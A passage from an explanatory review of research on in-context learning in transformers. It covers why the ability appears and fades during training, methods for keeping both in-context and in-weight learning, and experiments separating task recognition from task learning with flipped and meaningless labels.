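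Copying labels indiscriminately therefore seems to have helped the network learn to copy the matching label. This doesn't conflict with the HAPAX result of Şahin and colleagues, which concerned tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, whereas Reddy's network had only labels to copy. Reddy notes that larger models may use other mechanisms, and that some common training methods align the classifier with the labels from the start, which could make the slow phase unnecessary.

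### Contrast among the examples

In Reddy's network, indiscriminate copying was a temporary stage. In *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that training can also end with a model that copies indiscriminately. They wanted models that learn a task such as translation in their weights but can still benefit from new examples in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens the ability to use such examples. Bryan Chan and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning Google's Gemini Nano to memorise certain data could reduce its in-context learning.

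A common remedy is to put worked examples in the fine-tuning prompts. Malu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with random examples relied on their weights and gained little from a relevant example. If every fine-tuning example resembled the query, the models tended to copy from the prompt even when nothing in it was relevant.

In one case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained only on similar examples was asked to translate into Tamil a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report. It instead returned the translation of an example about a fire in Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison. The two sentences had little in common besides the word "Iraq". A model that had trained on more varied prompts produced a new sentence, although it referred to journalists instead of the study group.

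The researchers created the varied prompts with a method they call Contrastive-Context. In their main settings, half the prompts contained random examples, a quarter contained only similar ones, and a quarter contained one similar example among random ones. About a tenth of the training prompts also included a paraphrase of the query as a very close match.

A theoretical model shows why the mixed prompts might help. Its prediction is a weighted sum of three things:

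$$\hat{y} = a_{*}\,\hat{f}(x_{*}) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\, y_i + a_{k+1}\,\bar{y}$$

The first term is the answer from the weights. The second uses the individual labels $y_i$, weighted by how closely each example resembles the query $x_*$. The third uses $\bar{y}$, the plain average of all the labels in the prompt. The weights $a$ sum to one.

If every example in a prompt is similar to the query, a plain average of the examples works well, so the model doesn't have to compare them. If training mixes such prompts with entirely random ones, the model can learn to use the average when the prompt is relevant overall and its weights when it isn't. It would then fail on a prompt with one relevant example out of five, because that example would count for only a fifth of the average. With training prompts that contain only one similar example, the model has to learn to find it, and with random prompts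 added, it also learns to use its weights when no example is a good match.

In the experiments, Contrastive-Context gave good accuracy across the range from unrelated to closely related examples. The other methods did worse than fine-tuning without examples at one end of the range or the other. Tests for in-weight learning, in-context learning and copying also showed that the models kept a mixture of in-weight and in-context learning.

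There is weaker evidence that the contrast has to be within a single prompt. When Malu and colleagues mixed entirely random prompts with entirely similar ones, the models did as well as with Contrastive-Context, except when the examples were very close to the query. The paraphrases seem to explain that exception, since the two methods were equivalent without them on the tasks tested. The researchers suggest that even the most similar examples vary in how close they are to the query, so the simpler mixture already contains some contrast within each prompt. That is plausible, but it means the experiment didn't isolate the effect of contrast within a prompt. The results more clearly support varying the relevance of the examples from one prompt to the next.

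The results cover translation from English, database queries and similar tasks, with at most five examples per prompt. They don't include classification, so they aren't directly comparable to the experiments on characters.

### What these experiments leave out of real language

In the character experiments, the correct answer on the in-context test is always one of the labels in the prompt. As Singh and colleagues explain, a model can beat chance only by finding matching images and copying their label. These experiments test only a form of in-context learning that depends on copying, so they can't show whether in-context learning in general does. None of them includes a test like the capitals prompt, whose answer isn't among the examples.

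Each test is also designed to make one of the two sources useless, either the context or the information stored in the weights. Singh and colleagues note that the distinction is often less clean, because in-context learning can depend on stored information, and an answer that seems to come from the weights may come from a simple tendency to copy. The film-review prompt requires both sources, so success can't be credited to just one.

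The absent-class test is even harder to apply to a full-sized language model. An experimenter can leave a character out of eight examples and know exactly what remains, but ordinary text can make an answer more likely without containing it, as "pyramids" and "Nile" would for "Cairo". Experimenters also rarely know how often two words appeared together in the training text, whereas Chan and colleagues controlled the frequency of every class.

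Training also differs, because the models of Chan and colleagues learned only from their answer to the last item in each sequence, while a language model learns from nearly every token. Singh and colleagues came a little closer to language by replacing the drawings with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. In-context learning still emerged in some models trained on these vectors, although it peaked at a lower level and faded sooner. But the task was still to match an item and give its label, and the sequences had no grammar or meaning beyond the similarity of the vectors.

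## Why can in-context learning fade as training continues?

Chan and colleagues stopped training in their 2022 character experiments after 500,000 steps, while in-context learning was still strong. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and continued most runs to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked and then declined until the ability was largely gone, while accuracy on the in-weight test slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline in in-context learning.

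Chan and colleagues had seen some fading when some of the training sequences did not include the queried character. A network can solve those sequences only from its weights, so it eventually has to memorise. In the 2023 experiment, however, every training sequence included labelled drawings of the queried character, so the network could solve the whole task by either matching or memorising alone. It still switched from matching to memorising.

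Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that two other teams had reproduced this fading in different settings, one of them with modular arithmetic. In 2026, Kapl and colleagues saw the same rise and decline on handwritten characters, though their grown and looped models kept more of their in-context learning ability than an ordinary model of the same depth.

### What slows the decline

In 2023, Singh and colleagues varied the data and the network to see what affected the decline.

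| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Later decline |
|---|---|---|
| More classes of character | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per class (from 10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| Skewed class frequencies (Zipf exponent 1) | Much later | Slow |
| More layers | No clear trend | About the same |
| Wider network (longer vectors) | Higher | Slower |

None of these changes stopped the decline. With more classes or skewed frequencies, a network trains on most characters less often, so it needs longer to memorise them. That would delay its shift to relying on stored labels.

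In-context learning declines more slowly in wider networks, which suggests that it competes with in-weight learning for space in the residual stream. Wider networks might instead just be better at in-context learning, so the researchers trained further networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Width consistently helped the networks that had to memorise, but not those that had to use the prompt, so the slower decline probably comes from less interference between the strategies.

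L2 regularisation had the strongest effect. It adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

where the $w_i$ are the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As the researchers increased $\lambda$, the decline became flatter, until in-context accuracy held steady for as long as they trained. In some of these runs, in-weight learning appeared and then faded instead. When $\lambda$ was above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but in-weight accuracy never rose above zero, so the penalty was probably too strong for the network to maintain either strategy.

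The result suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights overall, which makes sense because one matching rule works for every character, while memorising requires a separate association for each. In-context learning still faded when the researchers penalised only the weights in the attention layers, but lasted better when they penalised those in the multilayer perceptrons or the image encoder. Other research has found that networks store much of their factual knowledge in multilayer perceptrons, so the penalty may have preserved in-context learning by making memorisation harder.

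### Flipped labels and misplaced labels

To find out what replaces in-context learning, Singh and colleagues trained a much smaller network in 2025, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no multilayer perceptrons. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, one of which matched the query, and there were 12,800 classes. In-context learning appeared and faded as before, but the network hardly learned to recall labels from its weights alone. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, it gave the right label on the in-weight test only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for random guessing.

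Suppose again that, in training, character X always has the label 24 and character Y always has the label 25. The researchers used two more tests to identify the new strategy.

The flip test swaps the labels, so the prompt shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network must then label X. A network that matches characters will output 25, while one that relies on the trained association will output 24.

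The misplaced-label test leaves X out of the prompt's examples but keeps its label. The examples might pair Y with 24 and another character, Z, with 31, and the network then has to label X. It can't match X to either example, but if it has stored a link between X and 24, it can use that link to choose between the two labels in the prompt.

| Strategy | Flip test | Misplaced label | X and 24 both absent |
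|---|---|---|---|
| Match the character and copy its label | 25 | Nothing to match | Nothing to match |
| Recall the label from the weights | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Use the weights to choose a label in the prompt, then copy it | 24 | 24 | A wrong label |

For the flip and misplaced-label tests, the researchers compared only the scores of the two labels in the prompt, so random guessing would score 50%. Early in training, the network mostly followed the prompt on the flip test. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, but the balance shifted towards the trained labels. By the end, the network gave the trained label almost every time on the flip test and scored 98.7% on the misplaced-label test.

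The network could therefore choose 24 if it was in the prompt, but could almost never produce it otherwise. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weight learning. A language model could do something similar with a prompt that lists "Beijing, Cairo, Athens" and then asks for the capital of Egypt. It could use a stored link between Egypt and Cairo to attend to "Cairo" in the list and copy it.

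### The same heads copy for both strategies

During the in-context phase, the network used an ordinary induction circuit. On the flip test, the first layer marked the label 25 with the identity of X, so a second-layer head at the query attended to 25 and copied it.

Later in training, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the label itself. The mark on a label then depended only on the label, so 24 had the same mark whether it followed X or Y. Singh and colleagues believe the first layer learned to turn each label into a vector resembling the characters that usually go with it. The second-layer head could then compare the query X with these vectors, find 24 and copy it. They couldn't confirm this directly, because the network appears to spread 12,800 associations across only eight second-layer heads.

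There is better evidence that the second layer hardly changed. The researchers put the final second layer and output weights into versions of the network saved throughout training. Except at the very start of training, each version, including those from the in-context phase, behaved almost as it had before. When they instead froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing from then on. The move from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

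Interventions on the network after training support the same account. When the researchers forced a second-layer head to give a chosen share of its attention to one label, the network's answer closely followed that share, so these heads copied what they attended to. Removing the first layer's direct effect on the output lowered accuracy on the misplaced-label test only from 98.7% to 98.5%, but removing its effect on the second layer's keys lowered accuracy to 57.5%, and removing its effect on the values lowered it to 59.3%.

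Copying is therefore different from in-context learning. The final network still copied its answer from the prompt, but an association stored in its weights determined what it copied. We can't tell which kind of learning a head supports just from seeing that it copies. We also need to know what determines where the head attends, and that can depend on earlier layers.

The result also makes induction scores harder to interpret. If an earlier layer changes a head's input, the head's score can fall even though its own weights barely change. A falling induction score in a larger model therefore does not by itself show that the head has changed or stopped copying.

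### Why in-context learning appears at all

The hybrid strategy present at the end of training can develop without in-context learning as an earlier step. Singh and colleagues showed this by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. In-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed on almost the same schedule. Even a network with only one layer could learn the hybrid strategy.

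In-context learning instead depends on the hybrid strategy. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned very slowly. But it learned quickly when they gave it the trained second layer from an ordinary run and kept that layer fixed. Thus the network learned from context more easily when its training data also rewarded the hybrid strategy.

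The finished second layer came from a network that had used in-context learning earlier, so it might have kept something from that phase. The researchers therefore trained another network only on misplaced-label sequences, which never reward matching characters, and used its second layer to train networks on in-context learning. This worked if they took the layer after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. Earlier versions hadn't learned enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

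They also switched the network trained on misplaced labels to ordinary data at different points in training. In-context learning appeared and later faded if they switched early, but it didn't appear if the hybrid strategy had already fully formed.

Singh and colleagues call this relationship "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition. Both strategies use the same copying heads in the second layer, so progress on one helps the other. But they require the first-layer heads to attend to different tokens, so the model can't fully use those heads for both. In-context learning appears first because it is useful, can build on the second layer as it develops, and forms faster than the hybrid strategy.

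Another possible explanation for why in-context learning appeared is that the network's random starting weights happened to contain most of an induction circuit. To test this, the researchers identified the three first-layer heads that supported in-context learning in their main run, then retrained the network from the same starting weights without those heads. In-context learning still appeared, though slightly later, and it faded more slowly. Other heads could therefore serve the same function, so a lucky start in those three heads doesn't explain why in-context learning appeared.

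### The change that made in-context learning persist

To test whether this account could explain the rise and decline, the researchers built a mathematical model with four vectors. Vector $a$ stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning, $d$ for the first-layer part of the hybrid strategy, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared parts. Starred letters are the values that training has to find. The loss is

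$$\bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. The loss multiplies a first factor, which measures the error of in-context learning, by a second, which measures the error of the hybrid strategy, so improving either strategy lowers the loss. The last term raises the loss when the network has both $a$ and $d$.

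The constant $\mu$ represents a small disadvantage of in-context learning. If in-context learning is perfect and $\mu$ is 0.1, the first part of the loss is still 0.1 times the error of the hybrid strategy, so improving the hybrid still lowers the loss. The researchers gave $d$ 160 entries and $a$ only 20, which makes the hybrid strategy slower to learn. In simulations, $a$ formed first, then shrank back to zero as $d$ replaced it. When they set $\mu$ to zero, in-context learning, the faster strategy, became dominant and did not fade.

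The researchers chose the terms to produce competition and sharing, so the simulation can't show that real networks work this way. But it does yield a testable prediction that in-context learning should persist if it performs as well as the hybrid strategy in the long run.

In-context learning's disadvantage probably comes partly from having to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid strategy matches the query to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that imperfect matching might explain the fading, because attention rarely puts all its weight on one place. Suppose an attention head scores the matching label 3 and the other label 0. It gives the match 95% of its attention, and if the output probability equals that share, the loss is about 0.05 nats. A score of 5 would reduce the loss to 0.007. This difference hardly affects accuracy, but over millions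 of sequences it could still favour the strategy with the better match.

For the 2025 test, Singh and colleagues replaced the matching drawing in the prompt with an exact copy of the query image. Each class still had 20 drawings, so the hybrid strategy was no easier to learn. In-context learning persisted in the two-layer network. It also persisted in a 12-layer network with multilayer perceptrons, but that result is less conclusive because in-context learning hadn't completely faded in the comparison run either.

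Exact matches are common in text. In the lease prompt, both occurrences of "Zorvan" start as the same token vector, so inductive copying may be at less of a disadvantage than matching drawings is. Film reviews with similar meanings but different words are more like two drawings of one character. If the explanation carries over to language, in-context learning that depends on loose similarity would be more likely to fade than exact copying, though none of these experiments tested this prediction.

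In-context learning may not always fade permanently. When the researchers added multilayer perceptrons to the two-layer network and used only five drawings per class, it faded and then returned, so they based most of their conclusions on the simpler network without multilayer perceptrons.

### Competition for the error signal

Two strategies can interfere with each other even if they share no heads, because training changes weights only in response to error. If a network gives the right label a probability $p$, the derivative of its loss with respect to that label's logit $z$ is

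$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

The signal to raise the right label's score therefore has strength $1-p$. With ten equally likely labels, $p$ is 0.1 and the signal is 0.9. Suppose the network then memorises the answer, which adds 5 to the right label's logit. The probability rises to $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 0.943, and the signal falls to 0.057. A circuit that could find the same answer in the prompt now receives about a sixteenth as much signal as before.

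The preprint *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* works out the average effect over a whole dataset. It studies a two-layer transformer that predicts the second token of a pair. Common tokens usually have the same partner, which the network can memorise. Rare tokens never recur in training, so the network has to find their partners in the prompt. If a fraction $f_r$ of queries are rare, and common tokens have an unusual partner a fraction $f_v$ of the time, complete memorisation multiplies the training signal for the in-context circuit by about

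$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

For example, if 20% of queries are rare and 10% of the common ones have an unusual partner, the factor is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 0.28. If the weights can answer every query, the factor is zero. Repetition partly offsets this loss, because a pair that appears $b$ times in a long prompt gives the in-context circuit about $b$ times as much signal.

In these experiments, the network memorised the common pairs first, which delayed the induction circuit. The preprint doesn't show an existing induction circuit fading. Without regularisation, a circuit that receives no training signal should stay as it is, so a weaker signal can't explain fading by itself. Something else must change the circuit's weights, and in the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues, that is probably the hybrid strategy taking over the first-layer heads. Once the hybrid strategy answers most queries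 correctly, little error remains to restore the earlier circuit.

Likewise, when in-context learning comes first, the network already gets its answers from the prompt and has little error left to drive memorisation. This might partly explain why the hybrid strategy takes so long to become dominant.

### Learning speed and relative error

Another explanation is that the strategies develop at different speeds. In *Differential Learning Kinetics* (2024), Nguyen and Reddy analysed a simplified one-layer transformer. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026), summarise Nguyen and Reddy as attributing the conflict between in-context and in-weight learning to their different relative learning rates. This fits the finding that in-context learning appears only if the hybrid strategy hasn't formed yet. In the four-vector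 model, however, different speeds alone don't cause fading, because the slower strategy replaces the faster one only if it also has a long-run advantage.

Bryan Chan and colleagues use a simplified model that chooses between in-context and in-weight predictions for each input, depending on which has the lower error. In-context learning should therefore fade for an input once the network has seen it often enough, but only if predictions from the weights become more accurate than predictions from the prompt.

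Their experiments with artificial data mostly agreed. They trained a small transformer on five common and five rare classes, with one labelled example per prompt. The example belonged to the right class 90% of the time. As the training set grew from 64 sequences to about a million, the network lost its in-context learning, and lost it sooner for common classes. With 95 rare classes, the ability lasted longer. When they doubled the noise in the items, the ability didn't fade, because noisy items are harder to memorise.

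This seems to conflict with the 2023 result that more varied drawings make in-context learning fade faster, but the theory can accommodate both results because variation affects both strategies. With one example in the prompt, the network can usually succeed by copying the only label there, so variation mainly harms memorisation. With several characters to choose between, variation also makes it harder to find the right match. To predict the outcome, one has to know which strategy's error grows more.

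Noise in the labels can favour either strategy too. Suppose each character has a main label, but its label is wrong with probability $q$, independently each time. A network that recalls the main label is wrong with probability $q$. A network that copies the label of the matching example is wrong whenever exactly one of the two labels is wrong, with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

If $q$ is 0.1, recall is wrong 10% of the time and copying 18%. But if the example and the query always have the same label, even when that label is wrong, copying is never wrong and recall is still wrong 10% of the time.

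Bryan Chan and colleagues did not always see in-context learning fade when in-weight learning could also solve the task. On artificial data without noise, in-context learning persisted through millions of training steps. On handwritten characters, it declined after a few million steps but never disappeared. The artificial prompts contained only one example, always of the right class, so the network could use the context without comparing items. The artificial-data result is therefore weak evidence that more demanding in-context learning would persist.

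One result went against the theory. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the handwritten characters, a network trained to use its weights never became more accurate than one trained to use the prompt, yet the main network still lost its in-context learning as the training set grew. The theory may be wrong in this case, or the researchers may have mismeasured how well in-context learning could do, because networks trained on prompts with a relevant example sometimes memorised the answers anyway.

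### Attempts to keep both kinds of learning

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that regularisation preserved in-context learning but left little or no in-weight learning. The only effective way they knew at the time to keep both was to stop training at the right moment. This requires testing for in-context learning during training, because the decline doesn't show in the loss.

Anand, Lepori and colleagues tried to control the balance between in-context and in-weight learning in *Dual Process Learning* (2024) with temporary forgetting, which involves resetting some of a network's weights during training. In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared several methods on handwritten characters and found that L2 regularisation and a version of temporary forgetting both did worse than an ordinary transformer. But they trained these networks for only 100,000 steps, far fewer than in the 2023 experiments,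 so the comparison may have missed any benefit from preventing a later decline.

Chen and colleagues think the conflict arises because a transformer represents the query and the context in the same vectors. They examined the query's final vector in trained networks. These vectors grouped clearly by character in networks with good in-weight learning, and separated by the label the prompt had given the character in networks with good in-context learning. Few networks did both well. The same correlation would appear if the training data favoured one strategy and the vectors reflected that.

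Their alternative architecture, CoQE, keeps the two kinds of information apart. One network turns each image into a vector $\phi(x)$ without seeing the rest of the prompt. Another reads the labelled examples and produces a vector $\omega_y$ for each label $y$ among them. The score of a label is the inner product of the two:

$$\text{score}(y) = \langle \omega_y, \phi(x) \rangle$$

The system also stores a vector for every label. If a label appears in the prompt, the vector from the examples replaces the stored one. On the relabelling test, the system can therefore use new vectors for 0 and 1. If the queried character isn't among the examples, the system can still use the stored vector for that character's label, 24.

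This design didn't prevent in-context learning from fading by itself. The part that read the examples gradually learned to reproduce the stored vectors, so the system stopped responding to new labels. Chen and colleagues countered this by adding random noise to the scores during training and increasing its variance over time. The initial noise had a mean of $\mu_0$:

| Noise | In-context accuracy (%) | In-weight accuracy (%) |
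|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 99.6 |
| $\mu_0 = 3$ | 81.9 | 95.3 |
| $\mu_0 = 5$ | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| $\mu_0 = 7$ | 88.2 | 77.7 |
| $\mu_0 = 9$ | 86.0 | 72.6 |

Chance on the in-context test is 50%, so without noise the system showed almost no in-context learning. The right amount of noise gave good results on both tests but somewhat reduced in-weight accuracy. Both the separate vectors and the noise are therefore important to the result.

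CoQE also did better with token vectors from Llama models in place of the drawings. An ordinary transformer stayed at chance on the in-context test, while CoQE scored 65–80% and kept in-weight accuracy between 94% and 98%. With drawings, CoQE's in-context accuracy dipped between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then recovered. The recovery is encouraging, but a run of 100,000 steps is too short to tell whether the ability would survive training as long as in the 2023 study.

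### Has fading appeared in large language models?

In 2023, Singh and colleagues hadn't tested large language models and wrote that nobody had yet documented fading in them. They suggested that language might delay fading because text contains many different words, most of them rare. The experiments from 2024 to 2026 showed fading in small networks on artificial tasks, or a related effect after fine-tuning, but none showed fading during the pretraining of a large model.

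Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano 1 to memorise where eight people live. Half of the names and cities were invented. They then contradicted these facts in the prompt, for example by stating that Kaitlyn lives in the invented city of Kjheergg before asking where she lives. The original model answered "Kjheergg" for all eight people. The fine-tuned model did so for four, gave the memorised city for two, and answered "Kxxh" and "Kjee" for the other two.

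Those last two answers look more like failed attempts to copy "Kjheergg" than memorised facts. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed it, so the strange spelling probably made the prompt harder to follow. The experiment shows that memorising a fact can weaken a model's use of contradictory information in the prompt. But eight questions asked after deliberate fine-tuning are weak evidence of whether in-context learning would fade over a long pretraining run.

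Some evidence also suggests that in-context learning does not generally fade at the scale of ordinary training. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising until training ended. But those models were trained on only 300 billion tokens, and a decline could begin later.

Language models also continue to need their context during training, because real documents keep introducing new names and facts that no model could have memorised. In the experiments that produced fading, the model could eventually use its weights to produce the answer, or at least to choose it from the labels in the prompt, for every training sequence. With real documents, $f_r$ in the formula from *Invariant Learning Dynamics* would stay above zero, so the in-context circuit would keep receiving a training signal. This makes a complete loss of in-context learning less likely. A partial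 loss is still possible, in which a model still uses its prompt for unfamiliar names but relies more on its weights for things that appeared many times in training.

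## Do examples teach a task or identify one the model already knows?

In the capitals prompt, the examples identify a relation that the model learned in training. In the film-review prompt, they also pair complaints with "foo", which the model could not have learned in training. Researchers call identifying a known task "task recognition" and learning a new pairing "task learning".

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define the difference by whether the model uses the pairing of inputs and labels. If it relies on recognition alone, its prediction for a query $x$ depends on which inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ the examples contain, but not on which label goes with which input:

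$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

If the examples only identify a task the model already knows, shuffling the labels among the reviews would leave the answer unchanged. The prompt would still show that the texts are reviews and the labels are sentiments, and the model could classify the query with what it learned in training.

Researchers can therefore separate the two abilities by changing the labels. The table shows what each ability alone would produce for a new complaint.

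| Labels in the examples | Recognition only | Learning the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | negative | negative |
| Random | negative | No consistent pairing to learn |
| Flipped, so complaints are "positive" | negative | positive |
| Meaningless, so complaints are "foo" | "foo" or "bar" at random | foo |

### Early tests with random, flipped and meaningless labels

The first large test suggested that examples mostly identify a task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in few-shot prompts with random ones from the same set. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by only 0–5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. If the models had depended on learning which label goes with which input,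 random labels should have removed most of the benefit of the examples.

Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3–16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5–16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The examples therefore helped partly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

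The small effect of random labels is less striking for models whose scores had little room to fall. Several models, including GPT-J, did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets when they predicted labels directly. When a task has only two labels, a random label is also right half the time. When every label was wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

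Flipped labels give a clearer test because the two abilities lead to opposite answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped every label in prompts with 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the normal labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that reversed all its answers would have scored 9.7%, so this one followed the flipped labels most of the time. The original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not clearly below it, so the examples could weaken their usual answers but not reverse them.

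Instruction training made Google's PaLM better at learning new labels, but even more likely to use familiar labels in their usual sense. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained model, was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the corresponding PaLM. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell to as little as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Not every instruction-trained model behaves this way, and text-davinci-002 is an exception.

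Pan and colleagues compared normal, random and meaningless labels on 16 classification datasets, using models from three families with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The meaningless labels were numbers, letters or symbols, assigned anew in each prompt. Reassigning them mattered because even "0" has associations from training, which made models more likely to use it for negative texts.

With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta did as well with meaningless labels as with normal ones. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Min and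 colleagues, who tested mostly smaller models. As models grew, normal labels gained an advantage over random ones.

Still, "learning" may be too strong a word for the second ability. A model that labels complaints "foo" probably already knew what a complaint was, and the models Gao and Gao studied failed when the class itself was unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models might map the examples back to concepts from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. They also found that meaningless labels worked less well for judging whether one sentence implies another than for judging sentiment, which is easier.

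### Flipped labels in newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025, preprint) concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero across eight models. But this measure counts an answer only if it matches both the normal label and the flipped one. Those labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

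A better measure from the same experiments is how often the answer matched the flipped label. With eight examples, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B matched it on 52.6% of short film reviews and 51.6% of longer ones. Its accuracy with normal labels was over 90% on both, so the flipped examples changed many answers, but the answers were still split about evenly between the normal and flipped meanings. On news topics, it matched the flipped label only 20.8% of the time.

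These results fit the GPT-3 pattern, in which examples weaken a label's familiar meaning without replacing it. They don't show that small models could never replace it. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for a two-label task, four times as many as Krishna Kumar. Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify each review as "POS" or "NEG", which supported the labels' usual meaning.

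Other tests on open models give mixed answers. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models could learn flipped labels, such as "non-hate" for hateful text, on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Both transformers and state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text as recurrent networks do, could do this, and transformers gained the most from additional examples. These findings are compatible, because a model can gain from more examples without fully reversing its earlier answers.

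### Looking for separate parts inside the model

Accuracy results show that recognition and learning respond differently to changes in the prompt, but not whether different parts of the model perform them. In the preprint *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) tried to separate the two by activation patching in nine models with up to 13 billion parameters. A "schema" is the type of task, such as naming a person's sport, and a "binding" is a particular association, such as Tim with basketball.

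To transfer the schema, Kim took the output of a late multilayer perceptron (MLP) from a prompt that matched people with foods and inserted it into a prompt that matched people with sports. The model then gave more probability to food words in 100% of trials. To transfer a binding, Kim took the whole residual stream at the last position of a prompt that paired Tim with basketball and used it to replace the stream in a prompt that paired him with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" 62% of the time. Kim interprets this difference as evidence of two separable mechanisms.

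The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the two tests defined success differently. The schema patch only had to raise the probability of food words, while the binding patch had to change the model's top answer. The two patches also overlap, because the residual stream includes the MLP outputs. Demonstrating separate mechanisms would require one patch that moves the task without affecting the association, and another that does the reverse. Both patches also came late in the network. In the 24-layer model used for the binding test, the patch followed layer 22, where the stream may already contain the chosen answer. A late MLP might likewise raise the scores of food words directly, without representing the task more broadly.

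Kim's account of prior knowledge is also inconsistent. One table gives a success rate of 83.3% when the model already favoured the right answer and 41.7% when it didn't. Elsewhere, the preprint swaps these figures and concludes that strong prior knowledge makes binding harder. The error breakdown covers only 11 cases. The model gave another example's answer in eight of them and never gave the answer it preferred without examples. This suggests that it copied from the wrong example, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

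In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the two abilities in attention heads. They define recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues, as finding the set of possible labels. Choosing the right label from that set counts as learning, even if the model already knows what the labels mean.

Their method uses the vectors that the last layer compares with the residual stream to score each label. Let $a$ be a head's output and $\hat{a}$ the part of it that lies in the space spanned by these label vectors. For two labels with vectors $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$, the scores are

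$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \hat{a} \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{a \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert \hat{a} \rVert}$$

Suppose the label vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A head that adds 3 to the scores of both labels has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0, because it favours both labels equally. A head that adds 1 to the right label's score and subtracts 0.5 from the wrong label's score has a recognition score of only 1.1 but a learning score of 1.3.

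The researchers removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were among the prompt's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the model still usually answered with one of the labels. Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and removing them had a similar effect to removing recognition heads. So copying seems to help in these tasks mainly by showing the model which answers are possible. Reddy's small network went through a similar stage, in which it copied labels from the prompt without matching them to the query.

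Some of this separation follows from how the researchers chose the heads. A head with a high recognition score writes strongly in the directions of the label words, so removing it should make those words less likely. The recognition heads also seem tied to particular labels. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, removing the heads they had found with the normal labels did little harm. If those heads could find any set of labels, removing them should have done more harm.

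It is also unclear how much the learning heads learn from the examples. They attend mostly to the query, and with normal labels they could be applying knowledge from training. When Yang, Cho and Inoue scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that the model could not learn from them how texts pair with labels, removing the learning heads made little difference. That fits their interpretation that these heads learn from the examples, but scrambling may also make it harder for the model to tell that the task is about sentiment.

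### When the examples limit the possible answers

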